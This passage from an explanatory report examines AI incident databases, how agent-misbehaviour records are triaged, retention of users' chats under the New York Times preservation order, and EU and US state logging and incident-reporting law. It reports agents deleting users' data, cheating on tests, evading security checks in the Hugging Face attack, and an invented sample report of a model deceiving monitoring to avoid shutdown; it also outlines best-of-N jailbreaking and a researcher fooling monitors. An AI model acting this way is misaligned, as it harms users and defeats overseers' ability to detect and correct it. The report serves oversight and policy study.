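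The AI Incident Database also normally excludes errors that stay inside a test. That rule would exclude the widened confidence interval and probably most of the 18 cases from METR's own tests. METR leaves out deepfake scams and other misuse by people, which the AI Incident Database accepts. An auditor therefore can't use one collection to check whether another is complete.

### Disagreement, missing fields and news coverage

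Most published research on the AI Incident Database's quality comes from people who work on the database. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and two sets of labels that researchers had applied to some of them, one describing the harm and the other the technical cause. The people applying the harm labels disagreed less when they had clearer definitions and examples, but some disagreement remained, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed.

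The study gives no figure for this disagreement, and a simple percentage could mislead. Suppose two people each label 100 incidents as tangible or intangible harm, and agree on 80. If each calls 80% of incidents tangible regardless of the details, they would agree on 68 by chance:

- agreement by chance: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68
- agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The second figure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.375 would be a weak basis for comparing types of harm, even though the two people agreed four times in five.

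Only 214 incidents had labels for harm and 188 for technical cause, at most 29% and 25% of the total. Counts of technical causes may therefore not be typical of the whole database.

Some of the missing facts are probably unrecoverable. News reports rarely include the model's version or its operator's configuration. Paeth and colleagues point out that developers may not know either, because their logs may be inadequate or destroyed. The technical labels deal with this sensibly by separating known causes from potential ones and recording the annotator's reasons.

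A field can be misleading even when it is filled in. The AI Incident Database dates all three of Anthropic's incidents to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed them, although the earliest happened in April. The editors' guide allows a publication date only as a last resort. Anthropic discovered the incidents on 24 July, so calculating the discovery lag from the database's dates would give minus six days.

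News coverage also affects which events get into the public collections and how prominent they look. The AI Incident Database has 34 reports on a Chinese state-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, but only one on the incident in which Google's Gemini reportedly reached protected systems at three real companies. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting are likely to be overrepresented.

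Clusters of new records can also appear because editors are working through older reports or researching a particular subject. Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, including a concentrated group from Kosovo. A chart of records by the month they were added would show a surge in Kosovo even if the events had happened over several years.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is growing as a share of the total, while coverage of others is intermittent or declining. The OECD's website notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The denominator of that share is the amount of AI news, which can grow much faster or slower than the use of AI.

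### Patterns, rates and claims of absence

The AI Incident Database contains several cases in which agents reportedly deleted data their users needed. A Replit agent destroyed production data during a freeze on changes. Claude Code deleted a course provider's database and its backup snapshots, and Google's Antigravity wiped a user's whole drive while clearing a cache. GPT-5.6 Sol erased most of the files in a company founder's home directory. A reader comparing these cases would suspect a common problem that could not be found in one developer's logs.

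Ezell and colleagues propose a way to turn such patterns into hypotheses by dividing causes into three groups: how developers built and trained the agent, the circumstances in which it worked, and its errors in understanding the task or deciding what to do. The deletions might have happened because training rewarded finished tasks too strongly, because users gave the agents more power than they needed, or because the agents misread a file path. Investigators would need logs to choose between these explanations, and public databases usually lack them.

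Common terms would make these comparisons easier, but the organisations don't yet agree on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places a group of agent incidents at Level 2 on a five-level scale that starts at 0. METR has four tiers on each of two scales, so the two organisations' ratings of "2" are not equivalent. In a step towards common terms, Paeth and colleagues planned to align the AI Incident Database's "issues", which are potential harms, with the OECD's "hazards".

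Comparing companies by their number of incidents is riskier, because the count depends on how editors divide events into records. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July affected three organisations and became three records, while Google's incident affected three companies and became one. The editors may have had good reasons for this, since Anthropic's cases involved different models and methods, but a ranking by number of records would show Anthropic as three times worse than Google.

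None of the collections can be used to calculate incident rates, because nobody knows how many runs the incidents came from. METR's catalogue has 13 incidents from the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and seven from the one for Opus 4.7, but these counts don't show which model has the higher rate. If Anthropic had examined 13 million runs of Mythos Preview and 1 million of Opus 4.7, for example, the rates would be one and seven incidents per million runs.

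METR could calculate a rate when it counted runs in its own tests. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. Including failed runs would change that figure.

The collections also can't establish that something has never happened. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack the first known case of its kind. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US Congress, believed it was unprecedented but said he could not be sure because companies report such incidents voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Atherton and McGregor likewise warn researchers that a lack of records for a country or industry doesn't mean no incidents happened there.

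Testing the monitors gives better evidence about unnoticed incidents. As part of the Frontier Risk Report, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. The experiment covered one company, but it tested whether logged incidents get noticed, which a list of known incidents can't do.

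### The case for short records

Defenders of incident databases can reasonably reply that auditors are a small part of the databases' audience. The AI Incident Database lists engineers, product developers, public relations managers, policy researchers and the general public among its users. Few of them could use 1,300 transcripts of several million tokens each, even if OpenAI were willing to share them. But they can read a 500-character description of an agent that deleted a customer's database and check whether their own agent has the same permissions.

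The editors' guide requires that a reader who knows nothing about an event can understand its title and description without opening the source. Editors must also write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where a claim is unproven. Raw logs are not edited this way, and a few lines quoted from one can badly mislead a newcomer.

Another advantage of public collections is that their editors don't need the developer's permission to record an event. They can rely on a victim's account, a court filing or a journalist's work, even if the company disputes it. By contrast, outsiders usually see logs only on terms the developer sets.

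*AI Incident Collection*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a trade-off between data that is easy to analyse and data that is meaningful. Simple, structured fields are easier to count, but context often explains why an incident happened. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that uses language models to give each incident severity scores and a confidence rating based on whether the reports contain enough information. Automation like this could produce more structured records, but it won't supply details missing from the original reports.

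These arguments justify keeping the summaries short, but an editor can still write one paragraph for the public and attach references to the evidence for the few people who want to check it.

### What an auditor would need to check the triage

METR published transcripts of the catalogued incidents from its own tests, so readers can compare its account with what the agent did. For the public cases, METR could only link to the companies' descriptions. Readers can't check how METR narrowed more than 100 cases of cheating to 18, because staff chose them in what METR calls a quick and ad hoc review.

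Most of what an auditor needs would fit in a few fields. The invented incident 31, in which a coding agent used the payments team's key, said that staff had searched 30 days of logs and found four similar runs. It did not give the number of runs they searched or how they decided which were similar. A checkable version might add:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Log references | Run 88, entries 4471 to 4478, with their hashes |
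| Search scope | All runs by internal coding agents, 14 April to 14 May |
| Search rule | Any attempt to use a key belonging to a team other than the requester's |
| Runs examined | Software searched 212,000 and flagged 61; staff read all 61 |
| Runs counted | 5, including the original |
| Runs excluded, with reasons | 41 had permission; in 12 the database refused the key; 3 were unclear |

The auditor can now calculate a rate of five in 212,000 runs, or about one in 42,000. This is probably a minimum, since the search may have missed some cases. The auditor can also repeat the search and read the 56 excluded transcripts, which would take a little over nine hours at ten minutes each.

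The exclusions may be the most informative part. In 12 excluded runs, the agent tried another team's key and failed only because the database rejected it. Leaving these out was defensible because the safeguard worked and nobody was harmed. But an auditor who wants to know how agents behave would count them, which brings the total to 17 attempts, or about one in 12,500 runs.

Database editors can't supply all of these fields for events they learn about from the news, but they could ask the developer for the missing ones and note any refusal. They could also record which sources they searched and when, and which reports they rejected. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth. Those logs and investigations would make the fields much easier to complete.

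The AI Incident Database has kept some of its rejected material for years. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) describe a backlog of reports that built up in the database's first two years because they did not meet the criteria for an incident. They argue that these reports still help people understand where AI could cause harm. The database now classes such reports as issues and also has a page for viewing submissions under review.

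Auditors can check rejected reports, like dismissed alerts, to see how much the triage missed. The OECD's models examine about 1,000 events a day. The OECD says in one place that this produces about 10 incidents or hazards a day, but elsewhere on the same page it gives an average of 30, so an auditor would first have to ask which figure is right. If it is 10, the models reject about 990 events a day, and if 1% of those rejections were mistakes, the monitor would miss about as many incidents and hazards as it records. An auditor could estimate the actual error rate by reading a random sample of 1,000 rejected events and counting the mistakes.

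A database could publish how many reports it rejects and why, and keep the reports themselves for auditors. Publishing every rejected report would be unwise, because some contain false accusations or private details.

Editors also need the rejected reports when their criteria change. The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under a growing set of rules, and its editors issued a much longer version of their guide on 1 October 2026. Suppose they accepted 600 incidents one year and rejected 200 reports of failures that happened only in tests. If they start accepting such failures the next year and record 800 incidents, the database will show a rise of a third, even though the total under the new rule has not changed. Editors who kept the rejected reports can discover this by applying the new rule to both years.

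## How long user conversations are kept, and the court order that changed it

Database editors can keep rejected reports for years because much of that material was already public. Users' conversations with AI models are private, and AI companies promise to delete many of them. OpenAI and Anthropic normally take no more than 30 days to delete what business customers send through their APIs (the interfaces that let other software use a model). In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to stop these deletions, and for about four and a half months the company kept chats that users had asked it to erase.

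### Consumer chats and business traffic

Users of consumer accounts mostly control how long their chats are kept. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days. It may keep temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same 30-day limit for deleted Claude chats. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, it may also keep a de-identified copy, without details such as the user's name, for up to five years.

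Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a default retention period of 18 months, which users can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. Human reviewers read some of the other chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes their history. Google says it has disconnected these chats from the user's account, a step meant to protect privacy that also prevents the user from deleting them. OpenAI makes a similar exception for chats it has already de-identified.

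Retention periods are shorter and more uniform for businesses that use the APIs. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, unless the law requires longer or OpenAI needs them to protect someone from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days as the standard, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for the Gemini API. On its separate cloud platform, Google may store prompts for up to 90 days if its classifiers find them suspicious, but by default it exempts customers that have a master agreement.

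| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit; the user can delete them | 18 months by default |
| Chats the user has deleted | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them |
| API traffic | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
| Flagged business traffic | 30 days, or longer if needed to prevent harm | Up to 2 years | Up to 90 days on the cloud platform |

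Complaints can greatly extend these periods. If a user clicks thumbs-down under one of Claude's replies, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years. The retained records are useful to auditors because complaints often mark failures, but they over-represent failures that users noticed and reported.

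All of these periods are promises in the companies' own terms, and an auditor would still have to check that the software deletes conversations on time.

### Safety scores that outlast the chat

When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety classifier's scores for up to seven. If it keeps both for the maximum time, the scores remain for five years after the text is deleted, as a triaged record without the underlying log. An auditor in 2030 could then count the chats that received high scores in 2026 but could not check whether the scores were right. A user disputing an old flag would also lack the text unless they had saved a copy.

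OpenAI's abuse logs for the API may hold a classifier's output alongside the prompt and response, with the same 30-day limit. An auditor then loses both the score and the text. This makes counting harder than if the score were kept, but it prevents a company from relying on a judgement that nobody can check.

Keeping only flagged text also means that an auditor can estimate how often the classifier's flags are wrong, but not how much misuse it misses. Suppose customers have ten million API conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them involve misuse. The classifier flags 900 of these and 10,000 harmless ones. A year later, under Anthropic's periods, the text of the 10,900 flagged conversations may still exist. An auditor could read a sample and find that only about 8% of the flags were correct. But the company would have deleted the 100 misuse conversations the classifier missed, along with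 almost ten million harmless ones.

The remedy is to keep some unflagged conversations as well. For certain business customers, OpenAI stores content in encrypted form and may retain "a sample of requests" in addition to what its classifiers flag. A random sample could show how much the classifiers miss. However, OpenAI does not allow human review of the stored content unless the law requires it, so an outside auditor would need software to read it.

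### What zero data retention leaves behind

Some business customers have zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's responses once the model has answered. Even under this agreement, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. Some features also require storage. If a customer submits a batch of jobs to run later, Anthropic keeps the data for 29 days, and it keeps files until the customer deletes them or they expire.

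OpenAI's version of zero retention has similar exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them. After notifying the customer in writing, it can also withdraw zero retention for a particular model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

These agreements don't cover administrative logs, so OpenAI still records changes to a customer's users, API keys and settings. An auditor could therefore learn who created a key and when, but not what anyone used it to ask the model.

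Large organisations can also hold far more records than the standard terms suggest. Anthropic offers them a Compliance API for retrieving records of their staff's activity. If it captures transcripts of agent sessions on employees' own machines, those transcripts are kept for six years by default. A company may therefore be able to retrieve the best record of what an agent did there long after ordinary API traffic has been deleted.

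### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's work without paying for it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. The newspaper also claims that the models can reproduce its articles word for word. Users' conversations were potential evidence of how often that happened. The Times and other news organisations argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were likely to delete those chats.

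On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". She wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Willison (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order also covered temporary chats and API outputs that OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days.

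In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the demand vastly overbroad and said that the plaintiffs were only speculating that they might find something useful. It also argued that keeping everything would break its promise to let users delete their chats. Within days, Wang declined to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place and noted that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings.

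The order covered people with free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and API customers without zero data retention. On 27 May the court clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and OpenAI says the version for universities was also exempt. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

Preserving the chats did not give the plaintiffs access to them. OpenAI said it stored them separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could reach them, and only to meet legal obligations. Users still had a reasonable complaint, because most had nothing to do with the lawsuit and they could no longer permanently delete a private conversation.

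The two sides agreed to end the general duty to preserve data, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved their terms on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI could resume deleting new data from 26 September, 136 days after the original order. It had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the plaintiffs had named, many of them small news sites.

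### What the hold could not save

A preservation hold can't recover what a company has already erased. OpenAI took up to 30 days to erase a chat after its user deleted it, so when the order came on 13 May 2025, the company could still have had a chat deleted on 20 April but not one deleted on 1 April. That probably explains why OpenAI describes the held data as running from April to September 2025. The lawsuit was more than 16 months old when the order came, and most of the chats that users had deleted in its first 15 months must have been gone.

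The hold also came too late to show how users behaved before they knew about it. The order received wide publicity, so people who had been using ChatGPT to read paywalled articles might have stopped. If deleted chats from the summer of 2025 contained few copied articles, OpenAI could argue that infringement was rare, and the plaintiffs could reply that users had become more careful.

The narrower hold on accounts linked to the named domains is a better model for most investigations because it preserves the evidence most likely to be relevant without retaining other users' conversations. If the plaintiffs had been able to name those accounts in 2023, OpenAI could have preserved far more of their history with little effect on anyone's privacy. But investigators can't use a targeted hold to measure how common a behaviour is among users in general, which is partly what Wang wanted to know.

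### A sample of 20 million conversations

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. This went further than the preservation order because it would let the plaintiffs read conversations, though only those in the sample.

A random sample of that size is very good for estimating rates. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced a news article, the sample should contain about 200 of them. Chance would usually move that count by at most 28 either way, so the estimated rate would be within about 14% of the true one. Reading all the remaining conversations would add little precision and greatly increase the loss of privacy.

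A sample is much worse for reconstructing a connected series of events. Suppose it contains one in every 1,000 conversations, and an attacker has spread a hacking campaign across 50 conversations. The sample has about a 95% chance of containing none of them (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). If it does contain one, the investigator still lacks the other 49. A sample of saved chats also cannot show whether users tended to delete the most incriminating ones.

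Removing names and account details does not make conversations anonymous. Someone might write, "I'm the only vet on the island, and my business partner has just been arrested." Anyone who knows the island could identify both people. Users also paste in CVs, medical letters and code, and software that searches for names and phone numbers will miss many identifying details.

De-identification can also remove information investigators need. Without account details, nobody could tell whether one person had copied all 200 articles or 200 people had copied one each. Replacing each account with a random code would solve that, but it would also link all of a user's conversations, and each additional conversation makes the person easier to recognise.

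### The case for deleting sooner

Privacy is the most obvious reason for short retention. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and some would say less if they thought the record might last for years. Data-protection law, particularly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is another reason. Businesses also have duties to clients and patients, and many must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or market-sensitive information.

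Short retention also limits the damage from a breach. If a company handles a million conversations a day, a thief who copies the whole store gets about 30 million conversations if each is deleted after 30 days, and 730 million if each is kept for two years. People often paste passwords into chats, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research cluster in July 2026 collected stored credentials wherever they found them.

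Cost is a weaker argument, at least for text. Storing one of Altman's "petabytes" of agent logs would cost about $20,000 a month at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. Securing the data, making it searchable and answering legal demands for it would probably cost much more. These costs may matter to smaller firms that store their own logs.

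The main argument against rapid deletion is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each version may look like an odd but harmless question. A provider can easily recognise the attack when one account sends hundreds of them in an hour, but only if it still has the earlier ones.

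Investigating slow attack campaigns requires longer retention periods. If an attacker sends one suspicious request a week for 12 weeks, a provider with a 30-day limit never has more than five of them at once, and one with Google's 55-day limit never has more than eight. If the victim discovered the attack only after the last request, the provider with the 30-day limit would already have deleted most of the evidence. Such a delay is realistic, since several of the agent incidents of 2026 took longer than 30 days to come to light.

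Harm to users can develop slowly too. For example, a person might become steadily more dependent on a chatbot over a year. If they used ChatGPT and deleted nothing, OpenAI would probably still have the whole history. If they used another company's app built on OpenAI's API, OpenAI's abuse logs would cover only the last month, and an investigator could see the earlier conversations only if the app's maker had kept them.

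### Leaving the logs with the customer

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses to accept 30 days of storage for conversations with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. It promised that staff could read stored conversations only in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and that a log that reviewers could not alter would record each inspection. These measures protect customers against a reviewer who reads conversations out of curiosity, but customers would need a copy of the log's latest hash to detect changes to the log by Anthropic itself.

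Many businesses refused anyway. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its internal use of them. By September Anthropic still argued that detecting sophisticated misuse requires stored data, but it proposed that customers store the data instead.

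Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a business can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any alerts to the business, whose staff investigate. The customer pays its cloud provider for the storage. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models designated as recently as November 2026, still gives 30 days as the default retention period, although Willing described the change as dropping the retention requirement. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time, until the new system is ready for them.

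OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a similar system two weeks before Anthropic did. The software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations and alerts OpenAI to the category and severity of any suspected misuse. OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversations even after an alert, but the customer can, and may share them to appeal against a decision or help an investigation.

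These systems are a clear improvement on deleting everything immediately, because the evidence exists for a while and someone can read it. They also move much of the triage from the developer to its customers. If a bank's own agent misuses a client's data, the bank's staff receive the alert and hold the logs, and they may have good reason not to report it. An auditor at OpenAI could count the signals but could not check how many were correct. To investigate an attack spread over three customers, the auditor would need permission from all three, and if one refused, OpenAI could be left with a gap it had no way to fill.

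## What the law requires to be logged, reported, kept and shown

Unless a court orders otherwise, AI companies mostly decide for themselves how long to keep users' conversations, and they have about as much freedom with the transcripts of their own tests. None of the main laws on frontier AI in the European Union or the United States clearly requires a developer to keep test transcripts for any period. The EU has a logging rule, but it applies to AI used in areas such as hiring and education. The frontier AI laws mostly require developers to write documents, such as safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports.

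### Logs of high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what a system is for. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs should help people spot risky situations and check how the system performs in use. The Act lets the company that builds the system choose the exact fields, except for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

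Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Regulators can ask the provider for its logs.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

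The words "under their control" matter when several companies supply one system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with staff of an Italian bank to examine recruitment software built around another company's general-purpose model. The company that assembles the software is responsible for meeting the high-risk rules but depends on the model's developer for much of the technical information it needs. For instance, it could log every CV and score, but not the safety flags raised by the developer's classifiers. If it has a zero-retention agreement, the developer will normally have no copy of the prompts, so the software company's log may be the only record of them.

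High-risk duties can apply to software that a company uses only internally. If OpenAI built a tool to rank its own job applicants in Europe, it would have to keep the tool's logs even if it never sold the tool. But coding agents and models in cybersecurity tests are not on the high-risk list. The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so it probably does not describe an agent that escapes from a sandbox.

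Even where the rule applies, six months may be too short, since Anthropic's fourth incident took at least that long to come to light.

### Incident reports on general-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models, and document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to one of the following:

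- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. Its safety and security chapter is much more specific than the Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with five days allowed for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm, the corrective measures and the root cause.

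If a developer first reported a breach on 1 March and resolved it on 31 May, it would have to send the AI Office updates on 29 March, 26 April and 24 May, and a final report by 30 July. An official could compare the five documents to see when the developer changed its account of the cause. This is similar to the version histories that some researchers propose for incident records.

Signatories must keep documentation of an incident for at least five years. They must keep documentation of the model, including descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Neither period clearly applies to raw transcripts, so a developer could keep its account of an incident for five years but delete the underlying logs after a month.

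The Code comes closest to requiring raw evidence in its rules for the report that a signatory sends to the AI Office before releasing a model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but too few to reliably find rare misconduct. If an agent cheated in 1% of runs, all five samples would be free of cheating about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95).

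Whether Article 55 reaches a model that never leaves the developer is doubtful. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties attach once a developer places a model on the market, and that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never on the market. There are at least three complications:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part in the attack, so OpenAI may have had duties because of that model.
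- The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run. A developer that plans to release a model may therefore have duties while it is still testing it.
- The Act's introductory text exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An internal agent that writes much of the code for a commercial product might not qualify.

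Article 55 probably does not cover a research model that the developer never intends to release. This gap is awkward because developers often test such models with fewer safeguards than the models they sell.

### What counts as an incident in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, and all three cover models that a developer uses only internally. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds.

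New York's act will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's. The details below come from the amending bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The bill covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

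All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically. An event qualifies in any of four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
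- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

These thresholds are high. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be reportable.

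Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack may not have been reportable either. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. They think the clause's first two conditions were arguably met. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and although the test was meant to measure hacking skills, OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. It is harder to show that the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage.

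When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to The Next Web, METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. That finding strengthens the case that the agents used deception, but it does little to settle the question about catastrophic risk.

The investigators could establish this only by reading transcripts. A developer that never read them might honestly believe it had nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena object to the clause for a similar reason. The developer has to report only if it is already fairly clear that a model was deceptive or dangerous, but the state needs the report to find that out. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report surprising behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures even when nobody has been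 hurt.

### Reports to the states

California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

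Reports under California's law go to the Office of Emergency Services, and those under New York's go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

The reports can be very short. The states' reporting forms ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. They do not ask for the discovery date, the cause, the model's name or a reference to any log. An invented report could therefore read:

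> On 9 February, a model in internal use deceived our monitoring system in a way that increased catastrophic risk. It altered the record of its actions to avoid a shutdown. We have stopped using the model.

A state official could not tell from this whether the developer had noticed the deception within an hour or after five months.

Developers may amend a report if they learn more, but they don't have to. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's first explanation of its 2026 incidents, which it later doubted, would probably fall within that exception. The Code of Practice would require a developer in the same position to keep updating the AI Office.

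Members of the public can also report incidents, so victims and outside researchers can tell the state about an event that the developer has missed or played down. Officials must review developers' reports but do not have to review those from the public.

The public cannot obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests. Officials may share them with other parts of government, and each state will publish anonymised totals once a year. The first totals are due from January 2027 in California, from January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Only a few companies train models this large, so officials may have to leave out almost every detail to avoid identifying a company.

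Large developers must also send the states summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. An event that falls short of a critical safety incident might appear in these summaries. But Arnold and Llerena warn that unless the law sets minimum standards for the assessments, a developer could avoid awkward disclosures by assessing its models less often or less thoroughly.

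In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but these penalties do not apply to them.

### Records that developers must keep

The five-year retention duty in the three state laws covers only information that developers redact from documents they must publish. These documents include reports on new models and, for large developers, safety frameworks. Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security.

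The duty to keep redacted text depends on how the developer writes the document. A developer that includes a transcript extract and then blacks it out must keep the extract, but one that writes only a general summary has redacted nothing, so it has nothing to keep under this rule. The rule does not cover incident reports, because developers send them to the state and do not publish them.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The amendments replaced the whole text and dropped this requirement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul had complained that the original act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments could have made the requirement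 more specific instead of removing it. The requirement would have helped auditors check developers' claims about their tests, though it might not have preserved the transcript of every run.

New York's office can still ask for more by making rules, and the New York State Senate bill mentions information after critical safety incidents as one possible subject for them. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to demand fuller reports.

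### What auditors may inspect

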